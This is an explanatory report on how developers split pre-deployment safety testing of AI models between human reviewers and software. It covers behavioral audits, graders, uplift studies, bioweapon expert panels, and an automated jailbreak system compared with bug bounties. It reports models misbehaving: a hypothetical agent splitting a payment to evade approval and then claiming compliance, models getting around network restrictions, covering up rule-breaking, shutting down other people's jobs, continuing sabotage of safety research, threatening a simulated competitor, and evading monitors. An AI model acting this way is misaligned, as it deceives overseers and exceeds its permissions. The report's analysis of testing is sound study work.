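# How much human review is needed in pre-deployment safety evaluation of AI models

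## What do people do in the safety testing of an AI model?

Pre-deployment evaluation is the safety testing of an AI model before its developer releases it, or before the developer's own staff start using it widely. The models are mostly large language models, the software behind chatbots and agents. Agents use tools such as a web browser to work through a task in many steps. Developers do most of this testing themselves and invite outsiders to do some of it. Much of it is automated evaluation, in which software runs and scores a test without a person reading each result, and it produces far more text than people can read. Human review is any step in which a person designs a test, attacks the model, grades its output, reads the record of a run or judges what the results show.

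### What testers look for, and what the findings decide

Some tests measure dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks or making biological weapons. Developers report a model's tests and safety findings at release in a document called a system card. In the *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

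A model with a dangerous ability may still decline to use it, so other tests measure resistance to misuse. Testers send harmful requests and check that the model refuses. They also send innocent requests that carry some risk, such as a question about the right dose of a drug, and check that it answers with care. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) summarizes such tests as checking whether the model did the right thing for a given input.

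Developers also check whether the model misbehaves when nobody has asked for anything harmful, for example by lying to the user or working around a restriction. They do this partly with automated behavioral audits, in which one model stages scenarios for the model under test and another scores how it behaves. A model that recognises it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, may behave differently as a result. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites the company's figure for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. In 43% of audit transcripts, evidence from inside the model connected awareness of the test to a concrete choice the model made. cheema objects that the company says little about how those choices differed from what the model would otherwise have done.

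Finally, testers attack the safeguards around the model, above all safeguard classifiers, which are separate models that block dangerous requests or answers.

Developers use the findings to decide whether to release the model, release it with more safeguards, restrict it to selected users, or delay it while engineers fix a problem. They can make two of these choices for the same model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced two forms of the same underlying model. The public got Fable, whose safeguards pass queries on some topics to a weaker model. A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Mythos, with some of the safeguards lifted. The company kept this arrangement in November, when Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) opened Mythos to applications from organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research. Anthropic set Fable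 5's safeguards strictly enough that they sometimes caught harmless requests, though they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average.

Safety testing now also informs decisions about internal deployment, the use of a model by its developer's own staff and systems. A model that writes code inside the company that built it can do damage before any customer sees it. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) accordingly covers a review process before internal deployment.

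### Five jobs, and one failure that passes through them

A hypothetical example shows how the work is divided. A developer wants to sell its model as an office assistant that pays suppliers' invoices. In the test, the office requires a manager's approval for any payment above $10,000.

Someone has to decide what to test. Here, a designer wonders whether the model will follow the approval rule when the rule gets in its way, and writes 40 tasks to find out. The designer also writes the automated grader, the software that decides whether a run is a failure. A grader can be a language model, but this one is a simple check that searches the payment log for any unapproved payment above $10,000. Because a model's output varies from run to run, the testing software runs the model ten times on each task, and all 400 runs pass. This result depends on the tasks and grader the designer chose. Anthropic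 concedes that when it describes a model as safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of tests someone built.

The next step is red teaming, in which people or software deliberately try to make a model or its safeguards fail. A red teamer rewrites the 40 tasks so that the supplier threatens to stop deliveries at five o'clock and the manager is on a plane. The software makes another 400 attempts. In one of them, the model receives an invoice for $14,000, sends two payments of $7,000, and tells the user that it has paid the invoice in line with policy. Red teaming is useful partly because it finds problems that nobody designed a test for. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4o, a model that can speak, which sometimes imitated the user's voice without anyone intending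 it to.

The grader passes the run, since neither payment exceeds $10,000. A person who graded only the model's final message would probably pass it too. Graders also fail runs that should pass. An Anthropic engineering post describes a flight-booking test in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the user a better result, but the grader marked it as a failure.

Reading goes further than grading because the reader opens the transcript, the full record of one run, with the model's messages, actions and any visible reasoning. Suppose a reader picks 20 of the 400 pressured transcripts, and this one is among them. The reader sees that the model made the two payments a minute apart and noted in its visible reasoning that smaller sums would not need approval. On real tests, this kind of reading can change a main result substantially. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates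 advanced models, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete at a given reliability, measured in human working time. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours, and that it fell to about 6 hours after human review showed that some of the model's successes came from shortcuts in the tests.

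The remaining task is to judge what the results mean. The team corrects the grader so that it adds up payments to the same supplier, runs it again over all 800 transcripts, and finds seven failures, all among the 400 in which the model was under pressure. The model may evade oversight when it is in a hurry, or it may have read the rule as a limit on single payments. The team also has to judge whether real customers would create that kind of pressure. Depending on its conclusions, the developer might release the model without the payment tool, add a block on split payments, or retrain it and delay the release.

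People can make errors of judgement even when the tests are run well. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, points out that a model's ability to spot errors planted in published laboratory protocols does not show that it can help someone rescue a failed experiment. One defence is to write the safety argument as separate claims that others can challenge. Anthropic does this for the risk that its models are misaligned (that they pursue aims their developers did not intend). Its argument has eight main claims, one of which is that its threat modelling is sufficient.

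People and software can share these jobs in many ways, and software's help with one job can weaken the work on another. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) splits an audit into six activities and decides for each whether to automate it, have AI assist a person, or reserve it for people. In the study, 71 auditors attacked shopping assistants with and without AI help, and the average success rate of attacks rose from 4.0% to 14.2% with help. But the auditors often accepted the software's judgments of what counted as a failure, and its draft reports, with little change. Testing shopping assistants is very different from testing for bioweapons risks, and auditors with more at stake might challenge the software more. Even so, when people simply approve a machine's verdict, the number of people involved overstates how much human review took place.

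### Trials in which people are the subjects

Some safety studies involve many people who do no review. In an uplift study, researchers give a task to people with and without access to a model and compare the results, for example to learn whether the model helps novices plan a biological attack. The researchers measure the participants' performance, much as they would measure patients' health in a drug trial. Adding participants makes the comparison more precise but doesn't increase the number of transcripts that anyone has checked. The study still needs people to design it, grade the plans and judge the outcome.

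In its explainer on safety evaluations, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, classes both red teaming and uplift studies as tests of how a model affects real-world outcomes, such as what its users do, rather than tests of the model's outputs alone. It warns that differences between human testers make the results of such tests hard to compare, and cites a RAND study of attack planning in which differences in participants' expertise were more likely to affect their success than access to a language model was. This grouping makes sense for interpreting results but not for counting human review, because a red teamer's task is to find fault with the model, while an uplift participant's task is to use it.

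### Early history, 2022 to 2024

Researchers were already automating parts of safety testing in February 2022. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang et al., 2022) describes an experiment at the AI lab DeepMind in which one language model wrote 500,000 questions, a chatbot answered them, and a classifier flagged 18,444 of the answers as offensive. The researchers presented this as a complement to manual testing and warned that a flawed classifier would miss whole types of failure. The generated questions could also lack variety. One version of the question-writing model, trained to provoke offensive answers, succeeded more than 40% of the time, but largely by repeating one kind of question. The word "invisible" appeared in 78% of its questions, as in asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible.

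For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers to try to make chatbots say harmful things, and collected 38,961 attacks. Each worker rated the success of their own attacks on a five-point scale. Three reviewers then read and rated each of 1,000 transcripts. Agreement among the attackers and reviewers was low, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. It rose to 0.55 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure and left out the attackers. Even then, reviewers who read the same transcript often disagreed about whether the model had failed. The dataset also contained no attempts to get malicious code out of the models, and the researchers couldn't tell whether workers who asked for bomb instructions knew enough to judge the answers.

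OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes attacks on GPT-4 by more than 50 specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, biological risk and international security. Their findings led the company to collect more training data on refusing requests for dangerous chemicals. GPT-4 itself already did some of the grading during training, sorting answers into categories, such as a proper refusal or an evasive one, according to a rubric that people had written.

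By 2024 companies had a routine for turning human findings into automated tests. Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) describes a process in which experts first probe a model by hand, and a language model then writes hundreds or thousands of variations on the attacks that worked. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automated attacker trained by OpenAI finds more successful attacks than human red teamers do.

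### What "how much" can mean

The 2022 crowdworker study shows why the amount of human review can't be measured in a single unit. It involved many people, though about 50 of the 324 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks. The time involved was more modest. Workers could complete at least ten conversations an hour, so all 38,961 would have taken at most about 3,900 hours, or around two years of full-time work for one person. Someone other than the attacker read and rated 1,000 of the transcripts, or 2.6%. The level of expertise was unknown.

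These units don't convert into one another. Another thousand hours from people without chemistry training won't establish whether a recipe for a nerve agent works, and a second team of employees won't remove the suspicion that employees want the product to ship. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that outside evaluators need, among other things, expertise, which includes knowing how evaluations go wrong, and independence, which rules out owning shares in the company under review.

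The share of transcripts that people read can matter a great deal when failures are rare. In the invoice example, a random sample of 20 of the 400 pressured transcripts had only about a 30% chance of including any of the seven failures, so the reader was lucky to find any.

How much human review is enough depends on what the developer wants to claim. One transcript may be enough to show that a model *can* do something dangerous, if a person with the right knowledge confirms that the answer works. The claim "We found no failure" covers only the tests that were run, and it needs an honest record of them and a grader that somebody has checked (the grader in the invoice example would have reported no failure 800 times). "Failures are rarer than 1 in 10,000" is a much bigger claim, because it covers runs that nobody has made. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*,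 calculates that ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100, with a 5% risk of error, takes 299 clean results. The same reasoning gives about 30,000 for 1 in 10,000. Even then, the test inputs have to resemble real use, and good behaviour on them has to carry over to inputs outside the test.

OpenAI argues that a developer who says its safeguards would stop an expert should test them with the strongest credible attack within a stated budget, and that simpler prompting supports only a narrower claim. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, considers the science too immature for outside evaluations to certify that a model is safe overall. It treats their results as a snapshot of what a system can do and where it is vulnerable.

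## How do developers divide the work between people and software?

At Anthropic, people write most of the test scenarios and decide what the results mean, while software does most of the work in between. The company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released to a small group of partners in April 2026, contains enough numbers to follow the alignment assessment closely. In this part of the testing, Anthropic checks whether the model helps with misuse and whether it acts harmfully or deceptively without being asked.

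### One assessment from start to finish

The broadest test in the assessment is the automated behavioral audit. It starts from about 1,150 scenario descriptions, most of them written by people. In some scenarios, a user wants help with something harmful. Others give the model a chance to misbehave, an ordinary task, or an odd situation that might bring out surprising behavior.

A second model, the investigator, turns each description into a live scenario. It plays the user, makes up tools and their results, and can insert messages that appear to come from the model under test. If one approach fails, the investigator can rewind the conversation and try another, so a single session may contain dozens of conversations. A judge model then scores the tested model's behaviour on several dozen dimensions, such as deceiving the user, flattery and reckless use of tools.

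Anthropic ran 2,300 of these sessions for each model it tested, covering every scenario once with Claude Opus 4.6, with weakened safeguards, as investigator and judge, and once with Mythos Preview in both roles. In earlier assessments it had used only an older model with weakened safeguards, to reduce the risk of a model treating itself leniently. It added Mythos Preview because that model was far better than older ones at drawing out worrying behaviour. The particular findings changed with the investigator, but the overall comparisons between models didn't, and Anthropic saw no sign that Mythos Preview favoured itself.

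This is decent evidence against self-favouring but weaker evidence against shared blind spots, since both judges are Claude models. Anthropic partly addresses this with Petri, a smaller public version of the audit, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 staged 362 investigations per model. Judge models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each scored every transcript. An early version of Mythos Preview scored at or near the top on safety. Anthropic does not report for either audit how often a person who read the transcript agreed with the judge.

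The audit's investigator can now give the model a real, isolated computer to work on. Some sessions continue from actual work in which Opus 4.6 or an earlier Mythos Preview did something reckless. Anthropic acknowledges that this approach would make a new model with equally bad habits in different situations look safer than it is.

A separate review covers the model's behaviour during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from this stage. Claude Opus 4.6 summarised them in several steps and rated each summary for surprising or concerning behaviour. Several researchers read summaries and related transcripts at many points during training. Their most notable finding was that the model in training sometimes got around network restrictions and downloaded data that let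 it shortcut the task. It attempted this in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%.

Successes this rare would be very hard to find by picking transcripts at random, since someone who read 1,000 of them would have about a 10% chance of seeing even one. If the sample held 300,000 transcripts (the exact number isn't public), it would contain about 30 successes, which one person could read in a few days once software had found them. This only works if the summaries preserve the relevant detail, and Anthropic gives no figure for how often a summary left out something that a reader of the full transcript would have caught.

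The last big source of evidence is internal use. Employees worked with early versions of the model and reported problems, while monitoring software scanned the records. The software found clear cases of the model covering up its own rule-breaking in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts, too rare for any team to find by reading alone. In total, Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with earlier versions. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation job, and it shut down every similar job on the server, including other people's, despite specific warnings to be careful.

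Anthropic admits that it didn't know how risky these early versions were when it first let staff use them. The automated audit struggled to imitate long sessions on networked computers, where the trouble occurred, and a 24-hour testing window before wide internal use also missed the most concerning behaviour. Some of the most useful human input therefore came from people using the model for their own work, but only after it already had access to real systems.

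### What share of the transcripts did people read?

Anthropic reports that experts inspected "hundreds or thousands of transcripts" and software generated tens or hundreds of thousands of targeted evaluation transcripts. The whole investigation took many hundreds of hours of expert time.

These words could describe very different shares of transcripts read by experts. If experts read 200 transcripts and the software generated 900,000, they read 0.02%. If they read 9,000 out of 20,000, they read 45%. Neither extreme seems likely, and a guess in the middle, 1,000 out of 100,000, gives 1%. But the highest figure is about 2,000 times the lowest.

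The share also depends on what counts as a transcript. Experts sampled transcripts "by a variety of means", so some of what they read may have come from training or staff use rather than from the targeted tests. Adding 300,000 training transcripts to the total would lower the middle guess from 1% to 0.25%. An audit session with 30 conversations could also count as one transcript or 30.

The total hours alone aren't enough to tell how carefully people read. If experts spent 600 hours on an evaluation and read 1,000 transcripts, they would have at most 36 minutes for each, and less if they also designed tests, studied the model's internals or wrote up results. With 3,000 transcripts, they would have at most 12 minutes for each. Twelve minutes is plenty for a short chat but probably not enough for a coding session that ran for hours.

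The most important detail Anthropic leaves out is how people chose which transcripts to read. A thousand transcripts picked at random would give some indication of how often the model misbehaves, while a thousand that the judge had flagged would mostly show whether the flags were justified and reveal little about the failures the judge missed. Anthropic also doesn't say how many people read transcripts, whether two people ever read the same one, or how often they disagreed. Reviewers in the 2022 crowdworker study often disagreed. The company also pays crowd workers for safety evaluation and adversarial testing, but doesn't say how many or for how long.

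In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which followed in September, Anthropic reports that the assessment generated tens of thousands of transcripts and that experts reviewed hundreds of them. That narrows the range for the share reviewed by experts to between roughly 0.2% and 4.5%. Anthropic describes the expert time as "many person-days" and also mentions extensive review with the help of models.

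The wording is too loose to tell whether this is a decline from "many hundreds of hours", since 50 eight-hour person-days would be 400 hours. Less effort could also be reasonable for a model only modestly more capable than its predecessor. Anthropic says it may skip expensive work, such as uplift trials, when a model doesn't advance the frontier and the results are unlikely to change its risk assessment.

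Software now also reviews the write-up. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model, a near-final draft of the alignment section and access to many internal discussions, and asked whether the draft misrepresented them or left out important concerns. The model's review found the draft accurate but listed some omissions, including two observations related to an incident in which the new model had read files outside the closed environment an external tester had set up. Anthropic replied that it needed the testers' permission to describe those observations and considered them less worrying than the incident it had reported.

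This check is inexpensive, and few people would have the time to do it thoroughly. It produced specific objections that Anthropic had to answer in public. However, an Anthropic model was reviewing Anthropic, using records that the company selected.

### What the published accounts disclose

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after Anthropic published that card, and the division of labour in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) looks similar. Before OpenAI let its own staff use Astra, it ran an alignment evaluation that could block that use. People inside and outside the company looked for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards, and automated attackers searched for more. OpenAI also retested the jailbreaks found in earlier rounds.

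The overview reports a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is encouraging, but the flags cover only misbehaviour that the monitor detected. OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its visible reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers tell it to.

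Some of the drop in flags could therefore come from misbehaviour that is harder to see. This is probably not the main explanation, because Astra also did better on OpenAI's other alignment tests and the evasion appeared mostly in tests where the model was asked to evade. People could check by reading a random sample of the runs that received no flag. OpenAI doesn't say in the overview whether anyone did this.

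The table compares what the two companies disclose about human effort. Most of the entries for the Claude models come from the alignment assessments, and the rest come from the biology and hacking tests.

| | Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts people read | Hundreds or thousands | Hundreds | No figure |
| Transcripts generated | Tens or hundreds of thousands | Tens of thousands | Over 54,000 simulated coding tasks |
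| Expert time | Many hundreds of hours | Many person-days | No figure |
| Experts | "Several researchers" for the training review | Panels in biology and chemistry; five biologists in a separate exercise | No figure |
| Outside testers | Andon Labs and unnamed partners | METR, with 10 business days of access; Frontier Design Group for biology | Outside jailbreak testers, unnamed |
| Checks on graders | Two judge models compared; judges from three companies in Petri | Judge for one hacking test validated against runs that experts had audited | None described |

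The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI because its overview is a short summary that refers readers to a full system card. OpenAI's empty cells show only what the summary leaves out. But readers can't work out from any of the three accounts how many hours people spent reading transcripts.

Outside testers bring tests that the developer doesn't have, as well as extra hours of work. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated businesses, had an early version of Mythos Preview compete with other Claude models at running vending machines. The model turned a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer, then threatened to cut off its supply to dictate its prices. Anthropic had done little testing of long competitive scenarios with several agents, so it treated the result as valuable primary evidence. It also regretted that it hadn't been able to give Andon the final model.

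Another outside test checked whether Mythos Preview would sabotage AI safety research. The testers never saw it do so when it started a task from scratch. They then placed it partway through a task in which the record showed it had already begun the sabotage. An early version continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. The testers noted that this setup may never arise in real use. They also warned that the lack of sabotage in the first test might be weaker evidence than it seems, because the model could probably tell it was being tested.

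### Who decides when the tests top out?

A test saturates when models score so close to the top that it no longer separates a worrying model from a less worrying one. People then have to decide on other grounds, which is now common for the most serious risks.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for models that could automate AI research. A model meets it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI research speeds up dramatically, probably because of automation. For the second condition, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it can attribute to AI. The company used to rely on automated research tasks, but recent models beat the best human results on many of them, so it didn't run them for Mythos 5.1. The most significant factor in deciding whether Mythos 5.1 met the threshold was that staff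 had used the model extensively in their own work, and it didn't seem close to replacing them.

Staff impressions can also outweigh a test that still works. In CoBench, an internal Anthropic test, a model receives a snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages from a past date and must diagnose a problem that engineers later solved. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse than Claude Opus 5, although staff found it somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggested that the score might be an artifact of the test, perhaps because Mythos 5.1 tends to run shorter investigations. That may well be right, but the staff who use the model every day work for the company that wants to release it, and their impressions are hard for anyone else to check.

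Anthropic asked its technical staff how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than with no AI. The geometric mean of their answers was around 4x, according to METR, the nonprofit evaluator, in its contribution to the card for Mythos 5.1. (The geometric mean is an average suited to multiples; for 2x and 8x, it is 4x.) Yet Anthropic estimated that overall progress had sped up by less than 2x.

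Both figures can be right. Suppose half of a research project's time goes to staff work and half to waiting for experiments to run on scarce computers. If AI speeds up the staff work fourfold, the project takes 62.5% of the original time, a speed-up of only 1.6x.

However, METR suspects that the staff overestimated. People find it hard to judge how long a task would have taken without a tool they now use all the time. A survey like this is better at showing that staff find the model useful than at showing whether progress has doubled, which is what the threshold depends on.

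METR's own assessment of Mythos 5.1 relied heavily on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few tests. The model did best on tasks with a clear score to improve, and performed below expert level on the two tests that required the most judgement. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Anthropic reached the same conclusion, but METR's agreement would be stronger support if it had collected most of the evidence itself.

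The dispute intensified with the next model, in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Anthropic's decisions on risk thresholds ultimately come down to "vibes". Mowshowitz says the company gathers a lot of data, the numbers go up a bit with each model, and then people decide whether a threshold has been crossed. Mowshowitz thinks most of these decisions have been good, but objects to the decision that Mythos 5.2 didn't trigger the threshold for automated research. A few days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by about 1.9x, and possibly as much as 3x.

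The estimate is so close to 2x that the result depends on how people treat the uncertainty. On November 10, the day after the model's release, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

### A manipulation test without human targets

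Saturation caused a different problem in Anthropic's test of political manipulation. Anthropic tells a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has had less training to refuse harmful requests, to run campaigns lasting several weeks on simulated social media: one to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting, and one to inflame divisions within a country. The simulated platforms ban accounts and limit how often the model can post. At the highest difficulty, Mythos 5.1 scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 on the two campaigns, and Opus 5 scored 23.5 and 26.0.

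Those scores fall within the range that Anthropic associates with its higher risk tier for manipulation. To reach that tier, a model must be able to run deceptive campaigns from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight. It must also be able to build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over the long term without their noticing. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the model had come close to the maximum that the test could measure and because Claude had simulated the targets of the campaign. Researchers cannot follow up with simulated voters a month later to check whether a reported change of opinion lasted.

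The reasoning about simulated targets is sound, but it applies to every possible score on this test. If a near-perfect score can't show that a model has reached the higher tier, no score can, so the test can only provide evidence that a model hasn't reached it.

Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5.1 could help people make known chemical or biological weapons was also uncertain, but the company erred on the side of caution and applied the matching protections. It did not treat the higher tier for manipulation as reached, though it says it is strengthening its safeguards and building a more realistic test. The released model also refused to run either campaign.

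A more realistic test would need human participants. Researchers could measure whether people come to trust the model and whether their beliefs stay changed. This would be slower and more expensive than a simulation, and researchers would have to design it carefully because they would be trying to deceive people.

### Experts and participants in biology

Biology is the clearest example of what expert review adds to a high test score. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a test of practical virology knowledge that includes images, while the experts who took it averaged 0.221. The model also passed the level Anthropic considers notable on two long tasks about obtaining a dangerous virus. Judged by these results alone, it appears to be better at virology than the experts.

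People who worked with the model on open-ended problems had a more mixed view of it. They found errors of scale by a factor of ten or more, and doses and yields that turned out to be guesses. The model almost never invented a citation, but it sometimes misrepresented the findings of work it cited. It also told users that practical obstacles wouldn't matter, and it readily changed its answers when challenged. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward.

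An automated grader that compares answers with a key would probably miss many of these errors, because they appear in long plans that have no key. But the expert ratings are limited too, because they come from very few people. The experts rated the model's help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (the rare insights of a world-leading expert). Two of the three chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while the third gave it 0. The biologists' median was 2, and no expert has yet given any model a 4. Replacing one chemist could change the results considerably, so the experts' written explanations are probably more informative than their scores.

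Anthropic also ran an exercise with Frontier Design Group that used the participants' own performance as evidence. Five biologists with PhDs were each paired with an expert in using language models and given 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered version of a crop fungus. The task was beneficial but called for skills similar to those needed for a harmful one. Two teams had a specialist in plant disease, and three had a general microbiologist. If the generalists matched the plant disease specialists, this would suggest the model was making up for missing expertise.

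The specialist teams scored only slightly higher than the generalist teams, and the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from which kind of team. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The specialists were still better at spotting small technical problems, such as a trade-off between resistance genes that act on connected pathways, which was missing from the model's answers.

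Seven of the nine participants who gave a rating said that the task would have been impossible without the model. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because all five teams had the model. An uplift study would have included teams without it, and would have needed many more than five teams to detect a small or moderate difference.

The exercise also doesn't show how much the model helps novices, since the biologists had doctorates. It is more relevant to Anthropic's higher weapons threshold, which concerns replacing rare experts.

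Anthropic's exercise for Mythos 5.2 covered two problems, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. In the results Mowshowitz quotes, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have done the first problem in 16 hours without the model, and 14 of 16 said the same of the second. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. At eight hours a day, 15 days is about seven and a half times as long as the teams had. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the model may have helped people produce flawed plans much faster.

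Mowshowitz agrees that these results don't put the model over the higher biological threshold, but wants Anthropic to say what number would have done so. He also doubts that exercises like this one would give advance warning of a model that suddenly overcomes its predecessors' weaknesses. Publishing a cutoff before the exercise would answer the first complaint, because nobody could choose the passing mark after seeing the score. Experts would still have to use their judgement to grade the plans.

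## Do people still find failures that automated attackers miss?

People still find weaknesses that automated attackers miss, but the best software now finds more severe ones, and much faster. This holds at least for attacks on safeguards, where testers know in advance what the model must not do. The strongest evidence comes from Anthropic, which compared an automated attacker with its own bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders for finding flaws.

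### Anthropic's comparison with its bug bounties

In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would match or exceed the combined abilities of the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty. The goal covered only the safeguard classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) explains that the company thought it might one day face attackers more sophisticated than its existing methods could simulate, including large state-sponsored teams. Anthropic was moderately confident it would succeed by January 1, 2027, and it met the goal on October 6.

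Anthropic (2026) reported in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, that its automated system, Anvil, beat the best human submission in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. Anvil runs many copies of Claude in parallel, and each copy adjusts its attempts to the responses it gets. Anthropic gave it the same eight questions that participants had worked on in bounties between April 20 and September 11, ran it against three generations of biological-weapons classifiers, and made one comparison for each pair of question and classifier. Anvil took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

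The 24 pairs aren't independent, because a jailbreak that works on one classifier may well work on another, so it is safer to count by question. Because only one pair was tied, Anvil must have won at least two of the three comparisons on each of the eight questions. If people and software were equally good and the questions were independent, software would come out ahead on all eight only once in 256 times, which makes luck a poor explanation of the result.

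A better objection is that the human side was weaker than "hundreds of participants" suggests. 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news account of Anthropic's technical post on Anvil, reports that participants in one bounty on the biological classifiers spent 430 hours over a little more than seven weeks. They found a severe jailbreak for one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three others. Their effort averaged about 61 hours a week, or roughly one and a half full-time jobs, and a state-sponsored team could put in far more.

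Anvil may also have had better feedback than the bounty participants, which could explain some of the gap between people and software. It has tools for examining the classifiers' scores, while participants may have seen only whether their requests got through. This is no reason for Anthropic to discount what Anvil found, since a developer should use whatever access makes its attacks stronger.

Volume alone doesn't explain Anvil's lead, though. For the same number of requests, its jailbreaks were more severe on average. Anthropic also compared universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work on many harmful questions with small changes. The three from Anvil were worse for safety than the two best candidates from the latest bounty, on average and in the worst case.

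Anthropic had said in February that it would judge success by whether its internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than the bounty findings, but it didn't define "substantial". In the end it relied mainly on the 24 comparisons, which makes sense if the concern is a determined attacker, who needs only one jailbreak that works. Using the best submission from any participant gives the participants credit as a group, but not for the variety of weaknesses they found. Anthropic set the goal, built the system and judged the result, and outsiders would struggle to repeat the comparison. Anthropic makes bounty participants sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers the questions, the classifiers and any jailbreaks they find. There are good reasons to keep such material private, but doing so means the public has to rely on Anthropic's account.

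The result is also weak evidence about failures nobody had thought of, because both sides worked on eight questions that Anthropic had already chosen. Participants would have gained nothing in this comparison by noticing a different danger. They also worked without Anvil. Researchers can give the system ideas to start from, and an expert using it this way might do better than either alone. Anthropic still lists red teaming and bug bounties among the protections it plans to maintain, though it says the specific methods may change.

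### Why different measures favour different attackers

Anthropic also compared Anvil with outside experts on two other kinds of safeguard. One kind stops the model from carrying out hacking tasks, and the other stops it from revealing reasoning that Anthropic hides from users. The table shows some of the results that 智东西 reports.

| Measure | Safeguard tested | People | Anvil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which this side's jailbreak was more severe | Biological weapons | 0 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
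| Types of strategy this side used | Biological weapons | 48 of 54 | 36 of 54 |
| Median score of the types only this side used | Biological weapons | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Successes under Anthropic's strict definition | Hacking | 2 of 22 | 24 of 24 |
| Requests before the first substantial leak | Hidden reasoning | About 102,200 | 435 |
| Severity of the worst leak | Hidden reasoning | Similar | Similar |

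People clearly lead on one row of the table, the variety of attack strategies. Researchers sampled attack records from people and from Anvil, and Claude sorted the strategies into 54 types. Both used 30 of them, people alone used 18, and Anvil alone used six. A developer with only Anvil's records would have missed a third of the types.

How much this matters depends on how the developer will use the findings. If the developer is deciding whether to release a model next week, the most severe jailbreak probably matters most, and the strategies that only people used scored fairly low. Anvil also scored higher on average in 21 of the 30 shared types. But a developer who is repairing a classifier should care about the 18 types that only people used. A strategy that barely works today may work well against the next classifier or when someone more skilled uses it, and Anvil could use it as a starting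 point.

The number 18 is uncertain, though. If a strategy appears in 1% of Anvil's records, a random sample of 100 records has about a 37% chance of missing it, which would make it look as if only people had used it. Sampling could also have missed human uses of the six types credited to Anvil. The sorting depends on Claude's judgement of which strategies are alike, and coarser groups would probably have produced more overlap.

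Success rates are even easier to misread. In the hacking tests, an outside expert team attempted 22 of the 24 combinations of task and model version and reported success in 11. Anthropic read the records and found that in nine of those, the experts had used another model, with weaker safeguards or none, for some of the work. Anthropic counts a success only if the protected model does every step itself, so the experts' success rate fell from 50% to 9%.

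The strict definition is right for testing whether a safeguard works, but it is less suitable for estimating harm, since real attackers can use any models they like. Anvil did better under either definition, with valid successes in all 24 combinations. It found the first success in each combination between half an hour and three and a half hours after starting. But the experts' reported rate is not comparable with a strict rate for another attacker, because the two define success differently.

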